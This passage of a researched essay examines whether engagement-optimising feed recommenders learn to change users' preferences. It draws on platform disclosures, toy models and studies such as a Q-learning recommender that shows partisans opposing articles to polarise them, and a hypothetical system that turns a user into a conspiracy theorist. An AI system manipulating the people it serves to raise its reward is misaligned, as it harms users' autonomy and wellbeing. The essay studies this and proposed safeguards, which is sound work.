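| Click on a link to another site | 0.2 |
| Open a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Mark "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
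| Report the post | −234 |

On this evidence, X does not maximise clicks, although clicks still count. Each weight is multiplied by a probability, so a click that is 50 times as likely as a copied link contributes as much to a post's score. Some readers of the code concluded that a single report would cancel 468 likes, and X's developers added a note the next day to correct them. A like is on average more than a thousand times as likely as a report, so the report term typically subtracts less than half of what the like term adds.

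Every positive weight in the table rewards something the user does in the moment, so X's ranking still fits the definition of engagement. The negative weights add some evidence of what people object to. Other rules lower a post's score for reasons unrelated to any prediction about the user. For example, a second post by the same author gets half weight, and posts from accounts the user does not follow get three-quarters weight.

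Published code is informative only to the extent that it matches the code a platform runs. Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that X has withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules, saying that spammers would exploit them. ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026) reports that outside researchers trained and ran the scoring model before the August release. This shows that the published model works, but not that X uses the same model and weights to produce users' feeds. In July, Musk promised to invite third parties to check whether it does, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

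The available information on Meta, YouTube and TikTok is older and less exact. According to Narayanan's 2023 list, Facebook optimises a weighted average of likes, reactions, reshares and comments, and YouTube optimises expected watch time. TikTok appears to combine likes, comments and play time, and says that watching a video to the end is a strong signal. Short videos are easier to finish, which may explain why videos under 15 seconds still dominated TikTok after it allowed longer ones. Watch time favours long videos and completion favours short ones, largely regardless of quality.

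YouTube and Instagram say they also use surveys alongside these main objectives. YouTube said in 2021 that it predicts survey responses for every viewer. Instagram said the same year that it asks people whether they find a short video entertaining or funny and predicts the answers, and in 2023 it described surveys as one of four kinds of ranking signal. None of these statements includes the weight of a survey answer relative to a minute of viewing. Without that number, nobody outside the companies can tell whether surveys strongly affect the ranking or only break ties. The statements are also several years old, so they are weak evidence of what the platforms do in 2026.

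Documents disclosed in court cases can reveal what a company knew when it made its public statements. In its rebuttal of the documentary, Facebook said that it wanted people to control how they used its products, and mentioned a daily reminder and ways to limit notifications. In a 2023 case, Massachusetts quoted internal Meta documents, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, on how people use such controls. Just 0.72% of users hid the number of likes on posts when they had to opt in, but 35% left the numbers hidden when Meta hid them by default. According to other documents from 2022, young users rarely changed their settings, and some found it "overwhelming" to try. A company that knows this can expect an opt-in control to change very little. These figures concern default settings, though, and are weak evidence of the targets that Meta set for its ranking teams.

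### Ranking by something other than engagement

Most platforms also give substantial weight to measures of quality, which score a post regardless of who sees it. Some of these scores come from paid raters and others from models trained on human judgments. Facebook has also used the "click gap", which compares the traffic a website gets from Facebook with the traffic it gets elsewhere.

At the workshop organised by Cunningham and colleagues, staff from many of the platforms said that quality and engagement often conflict. The conflict was strongest for political and health content and for posts that spread through long chains of sharing. Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts as they approach the limit of what Facebook allows, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". An internal Facebook analysis the next year found that posts with higher predicted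 engagement were significantly more likely to be low quality by the company's own scoring.

Some published results seem to contradict this. When researchers moved users to chronological feeds in 2020, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. But the feeds they left also included quality terms, which may explain the difference.

Quality terms seem to benefit the companies in the long run. Facebook kept a random group of users on a ranking with fewer of these terms, and the biggest effect came from switching off its measures against clickbait and against pages stuffed with advertisements. After a month these users were slightly more active than others, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. Narayanan notes that sending more notifications also raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. Companies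 usually decide whether to launch a feature after testing it for one or two weeks, so they could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion in both cases.

The evidence on surveys is thinner. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their models for predicting survey answers was correlated with long-term retention. They also said that other surveys had shown no such link, and that the result depended on the survey's wording and on how they measured retention. Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence, although they write more confidently in their abstract that surveys can increase retention. The companies reported all of this about themselves in a closed meeting, and a correlation would not prove that ranking by surveys keeps users.

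There is better evidence that surveys change what people see. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by how likely users were to call them worth their time, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. In another test, it also considered how likely users were to dismiss a post with the X in its corner. Inflammatory viral content fell by 8–10%, and users' ratings of whether posts were worth their time rose by 3.3%. A third approach favours posts that people with different political views all engage with. Facebook found in 2020 that comments with support across political views were much higher in quality than those that appealed to one side.

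Survey answers are proxies too. Workshop participants had often found that asking whether a post makes you angry gets very different answers from asking whether it would make people angry. Former employees have claimed that Facebook chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation.

Later studies have compared engagement ranking with what users say they want. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants chose the values they wanted their feed to promote, and a language model scored each post for how strongly it expressed them. Ranking posts by these scores produced an order uncorrelated with that of the engagement feed. Engagement feeds also gave more prominence to individualistic values than to others. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*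 (2026), young adults readily distinguished posts that draw engagement from posts that an ideal feed would put first. They also judged a feed as a whole, for example by its balance of perspectives, which no score for a single post can capture.

These results count against any claim that engagement ranking already delivers what people would choose on reflection. The zero correlation is striking because even a crude proxy should do better than chance. But a language model produced the scores, and the participants designed a feed without using it over time, so the results don't show whether they would keep using it or be better off for it.

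### Which mistakes get corrected

Companies have reason to fix some of the ways their feeds fail people, but not others. If clickbait drives viewers away, YouTube loses money, and a long enough experiment will reveal the loss. Much of the progress since 2012 has come from fixing failures like this. Companies have learned that clicks are a poor predictor of whether someone will return next year, and have looked for better ones. Retention is still a proxy for what is good for users, who can return daily to something they wish they used less.

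In early 2021, Narayanan writes, Facebook tried to rank posts by whether they were "good for the world". It trained a model on users' answers to predict which posts people would call bad for the world, and ranked those posts lower. The model worked, but people opened the app less often, so Facebook replaced it with a weaker version. As with the proposal that Stepanov took to Zuckerberg, the company knew about the problem and had a remedy, but limited the remedy because it reduced use of the app.

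Some harms never show up in the company's data. Narayanan imagines someone quitting an app for various reasons. If the posts bored them or left them feeling bad after a couple of hours, an ordinary experiment will detect it. If they slowly conclude over six months that the app has done nothing for them, an experiment would have to run for longer than most do to detect it. But if they leave because they think the app is bad for democracy, comparing groups of users won't reveal the harm, because damage to democracy would affect the group with the harmful ranking and the group without it equally. Such comparisons also miss the effect of parties and publishers changing what they produce, because users in both groups then see the altered posts.

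This is a serious gap in LeCun's reply. He says people should correct an objective whenever bad effects emerge, but the usual way of finding such effects misses most of the political harms on Russell's list. Facebook learned about the Polish and Spanish parties because its researchers talked to them.

Delay in correcting the measure also matters. Users were reporting worse feeds in the summer of 2018, but Facebook first reduced the term responsible, for civic and health posts, in the spring of 2020. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who moderated the 2019 exchange, saw delay as the weakness in relying on revision. He wrote that mistakes in objectives used to have small, local effects, but that a more powerful system does more damage before anyone can react.

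Russell's position also has weaknesses. He describes a machine with a fixed objective, but engineers change the objectives of real feeds all the time, without any resistance from the software. LeCun said this was because no current system is autonomous. Russell also said that Facebook had been able to reset its system and, in the next sentence, that "we cannot switch it off" because it belongs to a company pursuing profit. The obstacle there is the owner's interest, not anything the algorithm has learned to do.

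Russell also needs to show more than that every new measure diverges from the real goal. Every proxy does, so another example proves little unless the gap is large and hurts people. Watch time was a better measure than clicks for most purposes, and watch time combined with surveys and quality scores is probably better still. Measures have improved unevenly since 2012, and Facebook's 2018 formula was the clearest step backwards for political content.

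The largest platforms now combine many signals, so the corrections refute the first premise, that platforms maximise clicks, if it is read literally and applied to them. The corrections do not refute the proxy claim, because companies made most of them after discovering that the previous measure promoted bad content. Nor do they directly address the preference-change claim. If a system can learn to change people to get more clicks, it could as easily learn to change them to get more replies or watch time.

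LeCun's argument would gain most from a case in which a platform accepted a permanent loss of users to protect people from its feed. Facebook's decision in 2021 to give less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts may come closest. The company said the downsides of engagement measures outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects. It made the change after user surveys and heavy criticism over the riot at the US Capitol, about three years after the first warnings from its own staff.

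## Why a system rewarded for future clicks could gain by changing its users

Russell's second, third and fourth premises are that training takes account of later behaviour, that feeds change what people want, and that some people click more after they have been changed. In a small model, whether a feed would gain by changing people depends on how far ahead the system counts clicks, how easily people change, and how much more they click afterwards.

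### A feed with two kinds of user

Suppose every user is either varied or narrow, and the feed shows one item at a time, either broad (general news, for example) or narrow (for example, items that all concern one political cause). A varied user clicks on a broad item with probability 0.30 and on a narrow one with probability 0.25. A narrow user clicks on narrow items with probability 0.50, and less often on broad ones. Each time a varied user sees a narrow item, they become narrow permanently with probability p, while broad items never change a user's type.

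A myopic system compares 0.30 with 0.25 and goes on showing varied users broad items, so nobody becomes narrow.

A long-horizon system also counts later clicks, discounted by γ at each step. With γ at 0.9, a certain click at every step would be worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 10. Showing a varied user only broad items is therefore worth 0.30 × 10 = 3.0, and a user who is already narrow is worth 0.50 × 10 = 5.0. Let V be the value of showing a varied user only narrow items, and let p be 0.1. The first item earns 0.25 on average. By the next step the user is either narrow (probability 0.1) and worth 5.0, or still varied (probability 0.9) and worth V again:

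V = 0.25 + 0.9 × (0.1 × 5.0 + 0.9 × V)

Solving this gives V = 0.70 / 0.19, or about 3.7, so narrow items are the better choice. The narrow strategy is behind in a plain count of expected clicks for the first five items and ahead from the sixth.

The same reasoning shows how far ahead a system must look before changing people pays. One narrow item costs 0.05 of a click now. With probability p it produces a user who yields 0.50 per step instead of 0.30, starting from the next step. The extra 0.20 per step has a discounted total of 0.20γ / (1 − γ). Cost and gain are equal when

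0.05 = p × 0.20γ / (1 − γ), or γ = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20p)

| Chance that one narrow item changes the user (p) | Break-even discount factor | Rough horizon in items, 1 / (1 − γ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 3.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.96 | 26 |
| 0.001 | 0.996 | 251 |

However small p is, a system can gain by changing people if its discount factor is close enough to 1, while still below 1. But if influence is weak, only a system that looks far ahead has this incentive. The sceptic on the Effective Altruism Forum who thought the gain from changing people would be too small to matter was right about short horizons. But a horizon that is long in items can still be short in days, since someone scrolling through short videos might see 251 of them in an evening or two.

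The formula gives the best strategy for a system that already knows p. A real system would have to estimate p from noisy clicks, which takes a lot of data when only one narrow item in a thousand changes a user. The model also assumes Russell's fourth premise. If narrow users clicked with probability 0.30 or less, making users narrow would not be worthwhile at any discount factor.

### Incentives that a myopic system can still act on

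Setting γ to zero ought to remove the problem. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's input data caused by its own output, as when a feed alters the people whose clicks it will later predict. They call an incentive "present" if some behaviour would raise the system's score. A present incentive is "revealed" if the system would learn that behaviour given enough training, and "hidden" if it would not. In the two-state model with γ at zero, the incentive to narrow people is present but should stay hidden.

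Their main test is a game in which a program plays against its own previous move. The table gives its reward in each round.

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round but reduces the next round's reward by 1. Cooperating is like showing a varied user a narrow item, because both give up reward now for more later. A myopic program should defect, and ordinary myopic learners almost always did.

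Krueger and his colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still had a discount factor of zero, but large populations often ended up cooperating. Learners that happened to cooperate scored better and so were more likely to be copied, which spread cooperation. A different outer training loop had the same effect when it added up reward over several rounds, but not when it counted only one.

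One myopic learner failed the test even without an outer loop. It used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, and made a random move about one time in ten. In three of five runs it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. A program that mostly repeats its last move usually cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0, and defects after defecting, for −0.5. The averages therefore make cooperation look about as good as defection, although defecting would earn more in any given round. A feed could make the same mistake. If it has shown someone narrow items for weeks, it will record a high click rate on them, but the record won't show how much of the person's taste for them the feed produced.

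The result for outer loops is relevant to real platforms because companies choose between versions of a myopic ranking model by whether users keep coming back. Retention is measured over a much longer period than the model considers, so this choice could favour a version that changes users even if nobody at the company intended it. The comparison is loose because each learner's strategy in the game was a single number and cooperating had a large effect. A company compares a few versions of a very complicated system, and the effect of changed preferences on retention may be too small to detect.

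Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender. Showing users a topic always made them more interested in it, and users who liked what they saw visited more often. In 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further. Among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, those trained this way caused more drift than equally accurate ones trained without it. Below 60% they caused less, which suggests that only fairly capable systems could exploit the opportunity to gain by changing their users.

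The mix of users also changed, usually until only one type was left. This can improve the system's score without changing any individual. If a feed bores people with unusual tastes until they leave, its predictions for the remaining users will be more accurate. An analyst who saw only platform-wide totals could easily mistake these departures for a change in preferences.

### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, look at systems that openly plan ahead. They draw a recommender as a causal diagram, in which arrows run from each cause to its effects. One route to reward is harmless:

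recommendation → click → reward

The other runs through the person:

recommendation → the user's opinions → later clicks → reward

They include opinions because a record of clicks doesn't show why people clicked. In their example, two students click on the same three articles about university politics. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicks because his friends are in the photographs. The system has identical records for both, yet Alice is more likely than Bob to click on an article about national politics.

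Kasirzadeh and Evans call tampering "learnable" if the system can affect a user's opinions and would get more reward by doing so. A system "exploits" tampering if it makes at least one recommendation that the same training would not have produced in a world where recommendations did not affect opinions. This formalises the thought experiment about extreme posts from the forum debate.

The definition is very broad. A single different recommendation is enough to count as tampering, and the paper uses "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably. Introducing a chess player to a chess channel could therefore qualify, so proving that a system exploits tampering in this sense would not establish Russell's stronger claim.

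In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a recommender shows a user 30 political articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. There are five types of user. The "strong left" user, for example, starts with a 0.4 probability of clicking on left-wing articles and 0.1 for each of the other two kinds. Whenever partisan users see an article from the opposing side, they become more likely to click on articles from their own, up to a maximum probability of 0.75. This rule is loosely based on research in which people exposed to opposing views became more polarised.

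They trained the recommender by Q-learning, this time with later rewards counted, and ran it 10,000 times on each type of user. With left-wing users it followed a strategy in three stages:

- For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed mostly centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the user's leanings.
- In the second quarter it showed mostly right-wing articles, although these users seldom clicked on them.
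- In the second half it showed mostly left-wing articles to a user who was now more likely to click on them.

The recommender treated right-wing users the same way, with left and right swapped. It showed centrists, whom the simulated rule could not polarise, articles that suited their initial tastes. It used the same stages on partisan users who had not appeared in training, so it had learned a general strategy for partisans. This is the behaviour Russell describes, in which a system gives up clicks early, changes the user and gains more clicks later.

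However, Kasirzadeh and Evans found that the recommender earned only slightly more reward than a crude rule that picked sources at random for the first ten articles and then kept to whichever had done best. They find this worrying because training kept producing the manipulative strategy when a milder one was nearly as good. But it also means that manipulation added little reward even in a setting designed to allow it. The crude rule probably also polarised users slightly by accident, since some of its random articles came from the opposing side.

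The experiment used simple Q-learning instead of the deep version common in industry because the simple version provably converges on the best strategy. The experiment therefore shows the best strategy in this small world, but a large commercial system might never find the equivalent.

### Measuring a shift before it happens

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, 2022) proposes a way to estimate how a new recommender would change people's preferences before a platform uses it on them. The method first trains a model on records of what past users saw and chose, so that it can predict how users' preferences will change. It then runs the new recommender on simulated users and compares the resulting changes with "safe shifts", changes that the designers have some reason to trust.

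One safe shift is no change from a person's initial preferences. The other is the change that would happen if a recommender picked items at random. Carroll and his colleagues call this the "natural" shift and use it to approximate how preferences would change without a recommender.

The test of the method used simulated users, because nobody can observe real users' true preferences. The simulation's designers wrote the rules by which these users' preferences changed. The users drift towards tastes that they expect the feed to satisfy. Those with certain tastes also choose less randomly, which lets a recommender get more engagement from them. The simulation therefore assumes Russell's claim that predictable users are more profitable.

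Each recommender received three scores: how engaging people found its choices at the time, how engaging they would have found those choices with their original preferences, and how engaging they would have found them after a random feed. Higher scores are better.

| Preferences used to judge the items | Myopic | Long-horizon | Long-horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those the user has at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
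| Those the user started with | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those the user would have after a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Total | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The long-horizon system earned 31% more engagement than the myopic one, but its total was 35% lower. It had shifted people's tastes towards ones that made them engage more, and its choices would have been worthless to them by their earlier tastes. The myopic system shifted tastes in the same direction, though less far, and its total was 40% below that of the penalised system.

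That last gap is less impressive than it looks, because Carroll and his colleagues trained the penalised system to maximise the same three scores that make up the total, while the other systems were trained on engagement alone. The comparison between the myopic and long-horizon systems is fairer, because neither was trained on the other two scores. The penalty also reduced engagement by about 30% compared with the ordinary long-horizon system, a loss that the paper calls slight but that few companies would consider small.

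These scores came from the rules that the simulated people actually followed. A platform would have to rely on a model learned from data, so the team also tested one. When they trained an unpenalised long-horizon system on the learned model, the model estimated its total at 7.17, more than twice the true total of 3.36. The model still ranked the penalised system above this harmful one, which is encouraging.

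Carroll and colleagues simulated every user in these experiments. They acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive, and that real settings may differ. Their paper is therefore evidence that such an incentive can produce large shifts and that a platform might detect them in advance, but it does not show how often this happens to real people. It supports the cautious wording of Russell's July 2023 testimony, which cited the team's work, but not the unqualified claim he made that December.

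### Narrowing without planning

Platforms can't solve the problem just by keeping their systems strictly myopic, because a myopic system can also change its users. Suppose that, in the two-state model, varied users click on narrow items with probability 0.35 instead of 0.25. A myopic system now shows them narrow items, because 0.35 is more than 0.30, and they become narrow one by one. The system gives no weight to this change and would behave the same way if people never changed.

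Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, studied this kind of loop in detail. In the simplest version of their model, a person's interest in an item changes each time the feed shows it:

next interest = (1 + k) × present interest + b

If k is between −2 and 0, interest settles at a fixed level as the person keeps seeing the item. With k = −0.2 and b = 0.1, it settles at 0.5. If k is above 0, interest almost always grows without limit in one direction or the other. With k = 0.02 and b = 0, an interest of 1 doubles after about 35 showings. Jiang and his colleagues prove similar results for interests that change partly at random. Roughly, interest eventually goes to extremes if it tends to rise once high and fall once low.

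They then simulated a user and a recommender that showed five of 100 items in each of 5,000 rounds. For each item, a click moved the user's interest by a small fixed amount, and passing over the item moved it equally far in the opposite direction. They compared five recommenders. One chose at random, one always picked the items the user currently liked most, and two were bandit methods that mixed favourites with experiments. The fifth picked the items that clicks reinforced fastest, which maximises clicks in the long run.

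Every recommender except the random one soon narrowed both the feed and the user's strongest interests to the same five items. The long-run maximiser changed the user's interests fastest, followed by the recommender that picked current favourites and then the bandits. Interests drifted even under the random recommender, though much more slowly, so in this model planning speeds up a process that happens anyway.

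The outcome depends on the assumption that seeing more of something makes people want more of it. For many items the reverse is true. Most people who have watched eight videos about mending bicycles don't want another. A long horizon can help in such cases. Suppose narrow items still get more clicks from varied users than broad items do (0.35 against 0.30), but each one shown has a 0.1 chance of leaving the user permanently bored, and bored users click on anything with probability only 0.20. A myopic system shows the narrow items and ends up with bored users. A system with a discount factor above 0.83 shows broad items and keeps people interested. Facebook's long experiment with clickbait resembles this case, since an early gain in activity later turned into a loss.

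Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) reach a compatible but more general conclusion in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Under weak conditions, a long enough horizon always creates some incentive to influence people, but shortening the horizon can create other incentives. Making a system myopic is therefore a partial remedy, and how much it helps depends on which changes in people increase the reward quickly and which do so slowly.

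Feedback loops also arise outside simulations. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large field experiment in which a recommender learned from people's behaviour during a temporary campaign for a social good, and this had a lasting effect on engagement. The experiment is evidence of a loop but not necessarily of changed preferences, because the campaign may have uncovered interests that people already had.

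Most of these models treat users as passive, but two papers from 2025 drop that assumption. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models people who react to recommendations instead of always absorbing them. Under some conditions, the recommendations eventually stop directly affecting their opinions. In the two-state model, p would then fall towards zero as people learn to resist, and the incentive to change them would disappear with it. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025), users have fixed preferences but adjust what they click on to steer the algorithm, for example by skipping a tempting video to avoid seeing more like it. Their clicks then change although their preferences have not, which makes click records even harder to interpret.

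Jiang and his colleagues suggest two remedies for runaway interests: continual random exploration, and a supply of new items that grows at least in proportion to time, so that no item has to be shown repeatedly. The new items helped the random recommender and the bandits, but not the recommender that always chose the user's current favourites or the one that maximised long-run clicks. In the paper, an "item" can also be a whole category, and the remedy looks weaker for categories because a platform gets millions of new videos but not millions of new subjects. It could offer endless new videos about one conspiracy theory.

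### Taking away the incentive

A penalty for changing people has the side effect of rewarding a system for keeping them as they are. If a user is about to lose interest in gambling, the system has a reason to keep them interested. Krueger and his colleagues had already pointed out that having no incentive to change people is different from having an incentive to keep them the same, and is often better.

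In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to remove the incentive to change users altogether. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it, as with a person's political beliefs. The designers forecast how the delicate part would develop under some default behaviour, then score each possible action as if that forecast would come true whatever the system did. The score therefore leaves out any reward the system would gain by changing those beliefs.

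In the original two-state model, the delicate part is whether the user is varied or narrow. The calculation treats a varied user as varied at every later step, so a broad item is always worth 0.30 and a narrow one 0.25. The system therefore gains nothing by making the user narrow, and it shows broad items at any discount factor, even 0.999. If the user becomes narrow for another reason, such as a friend's influence, the system detects the change and starts showing narrow items.

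Farquhar and his colleagues tested the method in the toy news recommender that Krueger's team had built. They tried three defaults: tastes stay as they are today, tastes follow an assumed natural trend, or tastes develop as they would under a random recommender. All three slowed the drift in users' interests with little loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. The random-recommender default did slightly better than the others.

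Interests still drifted, because the toy world makes people more interested in whatever they see. Even random recommendations change their interests, and accurate ones change them faster because they repeat the same topics. The method is safe only if the delicate part is what Farquhar and colleagues call "stable", meaning that behaviour not meant to influence it seldom does harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since people already face persuasion from many directions. But the method would fail, they say, if the posts a person finds most interesting today would also radicalise them. This is the two-state model with 0.35 in place of 0.25, where removing the incentive to change people makes no difference because narrow items already get more immediate clicks.

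The method would also be hard to use on a real platform. It depends on effects that no experiment can measure beyond a single step, so designers would have to trust a simulation of their users. They would also need some way to observe users' beliefs. Someone must also decide what counts as delicate, and that decision determines which changes in users the system can still pursue. In the test, Farquhar and his colleagues protected users' interests but left the system free to increase their loyalty, because they considered it acceptable to build loyalty through good service. Anyone worried about compulsive use would want to protect loyalty as well.

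The simplest default, rewarding the system for pleasing a frozen model of the user's preferences, has another drawback because, as Kasirzadeh and Evans point out, people also change on their own. A user who becomes interested in politics would be badly served by a feed that still relied on the old model. Updating the model from the user's clicks would fix this, but the system could then gain by changing the user again. To avoid both problems, designers would have to separate the changes a feed caused from those that would have happened anyway.

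### Which changes count as natural

The safe shifts and the default behaviours all depend on some idea of how a person would have developed without interference, and many researchers doubt that a neutral baseline of this kind exists. A random feed isn't neutral, because it reflects whatever people happen to post. If most posts are angry, a random selection will be mostly angry too. Jiang's simulated user also drifted under random recommendations. Carroll and his colleagues chose the random feed in 2022 as a practical substitute for how people would change if they could see everything available and choose freely, which they could not measure.

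The main example in the 2024 paper by Carroll, Foote and three others, again including Russell, is a system that can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Bob hates the idea at first, so the first such post scores −100. Once he has changed, he loves conspiracy theories, and each later post scores +100. A system that adds up Bob's reactions as they happen will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead. According to Carroll and colleagues, a recommender trained by reinforcement learning on engagement effectively pursues this goal, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

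Judging recommendations by Bob's initial preferences protects him only if he starts out sceptical. If he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep recommending conspiracy content to him forever, even if he would otherwise have lost interest. The paper compares eight rules for deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count, and finds fault with all of them. Some reward influence that people would object to, while others are so cautious that in many situations the system could do nothing.

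A more sophisticated formula may not help, because the right answer can depend on facts that aren't in the numbers. In the two-state model, "narrow" could describe somebody who now believes a conspiracy theory or somebody who has come to love opera. The click probabilities, p and the discount factor are the same in both cases, but most people would want to prevent the first change and would welcome the second.

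Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, reject the idea that people have preferences before anything influences them. They draw on decades of psychology to argue that people form preferences by acting, using tools and dealing with others. On this view, a feed is one influence among many, and there is no uninfluenced person to compare its users with. Even asking people what they want can affect the answer, since the wording and order of questions alter what they report. A platform that surveyed its users to establish a baseline would therefore already have influenced them slightly.

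Kanwal and Tran also divide preferences into layers: passing wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and general values. This usefully corrects the simulations, which mostly reduce a person to a set of current interests. A feed that leaves someone wanting more cooking videos this week has changed only the top layer, passing wants. Russell's warnings about democracy concern much deeper layers, and a rise in clicks does not show which layer has changed.

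The lack of a neutral baseline is a serious objection to any system that claims to find the one correct amount of influence, but a weaker objection to using baselines as warning signs. In the 2022 simulation, the long-horizon system scored worse than the myopic one both by people's original preferences and by those they would have had after a random feed. Neither standard is neutral, but they have different faults, so when a system does worse by both, a platform has good reason to look more closely at it. Carroll, Foote and their co-authors are cautiously optimistic. They point out that people help friends whose wishes change, usually in ways that both sides find acceptable, without any theory of whose wishes should count.

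## Whether deployed systems have learned to change their users

Engineers at Facebook, YouTube and Kuaishou have published accounts of feeds and notification systems that count later rewards, so readers can check how closely real products resemble the simulations. The four design choices that matter most are the state (what the system knows about the user when it chooses), the action (what it can choose), the reward, and the horizon (how far ahead rewards count).

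### An evening, a few weeks or a single video

Gauci, Conti and colleagues (2018), in *Horizon*, described how Facebook used reinforcement learning to decide which notifications to push to people's phones. The system either sends or drops each candidate notification. The state consists of features of the person and the notification. The reward counts the person's interactions and activity on Facebook, minus a penalty for each notification sent. A neural network estimates the long-run value of both actions, and the system sends the notification if the estimated value of sending it exceeds that of dropping it by a large enough margin.

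Gauci and colleagues give no discount factor. They trained a second version, for administrators of Facebook pages, on several weeks of data so that it would pick up slow responses. It was meant to identify administrators who would stay active long term if Facebook kept notifying them. A system like this might change how often people check Facebook, but it does not choose what their feeds show.

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes how YouTube's system chooses videos using an adapted form of REINFORCE, a method that makes a choice more likely when high rewards have followed it. The state is a list of numbers that a neural network updates as the user watches, and the action is a choice among millions of videos. The reward reflects several kinds of activity and is zero for a video the user does not click. Each choice is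 credited with rewards over a window of 4 to 10 hours, so the system can learn that one video tends to start a long evening of viewing, but what the user does next week doesn't count. If a user sees 20 recommendations in that window, showing narrow videos would increase the total reward in the two-state model only if each one had a better than 1 in 76 chance of changing the user permanently.

A later YouTube system, SlateQ, optimises over a longer period. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) describes using it to choose the whole set of videos on the homepage. The state includes the user's history and past responses, and the reward is engagement. SlateQ discounts future engagement by the time between visits instead of by the number of recommendations, and excludes engagement after a fixed, unpublished number of days.

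Kuaishou has gone further by rewarding a system for bringing people back. *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) describes a learner that takes as input the user's profile, recent behaviour and the candidate videos. It then sets eight weights in the ranking formula, for predictions such as watch time, likes and comments. Its reward is larger the sooner the user reopens the app, and also includes credit for watch time and interactions. Its discount factor of 0.95 applies once per session, which gives a horizon of roughly 20 sessions. That is about a week for someone who opens the app three times a day, and nearly three weeks for someone who opens it once a day.

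Some newer systems use a large model to generate recommendations directly, then tune the model by reinforcement learning, which does not have to optimise for later rewards. In Kuaishou's *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), the model proposes many items, a separate reward model scores them, and training makes the high scorers more likely. The aim is to find the item with the highest reward, so this tuning appears to be myopic. In a one-week test, OneRec raised time in the app by 0.54% in one setting and 1.24% in another. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) reports further gains of 0.467% and 0.741%. It also covers training on rewards taken from users' real responses, which mostly increased time in the app, whereas training with the reward model mostly increased likes and other interactions.

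No published horizon is known to extend to months. A system that looks a few hours ahead could still learn to exploit quick changes, such as a shift in mood or growing absorption in one subject, but it would get almost no credit for making someone more extreme over a year, the kind of change that worries Russell.

### What the reported gains are evidence of

*RecoMind* (2025) adds a test on 40 million users of a video platform. Its system picked the videos with the highest predicted value over the current session.

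| System | Horizon | Compared with | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook notifications (Gauci and colleagues) | Not stated | Predictions of clicks and interactions | "Significant" rise in activity, no figure |
| YouTube (Chen and colleagues) | 4–10 hours | The same reward and horizon, with a simpler correction for biased data | Watch time +0.85% |
| YouTube (Ie and colleagues) | Some number of days | A myopic version of the same network | More engagement time, shown only in a chart |
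| *RecoMind* | One session | A system that picks for the immediate response | Videos watched +8.85%, watches of at least 10 seconds +15.81% |
| Kuaishou (Cai and colleagues) | About 20 sessions | Automated search for good ranking weights | App openings +0.450%, daily users +0.2% |

Most of these comparisons provide little evidence about the effect of optimising for later rewards. Facebook, for example, changed the reward and the time horizon together. In the Effective Altruism Forum thread about Russell's paragraph, one participant became more worried on learning that Facebook had used a method that counts later rewards, but also noted that the paper doesn't show whether a myopic bandit would have done as well.

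The 0.85% gain in YouTube's 2018 tests came from a correction that accounts for a page showing several videos at once. A longer horizon did not produce the gain, because both groups had the same reward and horizon.

Kuaishou's clearest evidence on how the learner's planning horizon affects when users return comes from a simulator. Simulated users came back after 1.961 days on average when a basic version of the learner counted future sessions, and after 2.001 days when it counted only the current one. Cai and colleagues report that a discount factor of 0.95 also outperformed other values in the live app, but they give no figures for that comparison.

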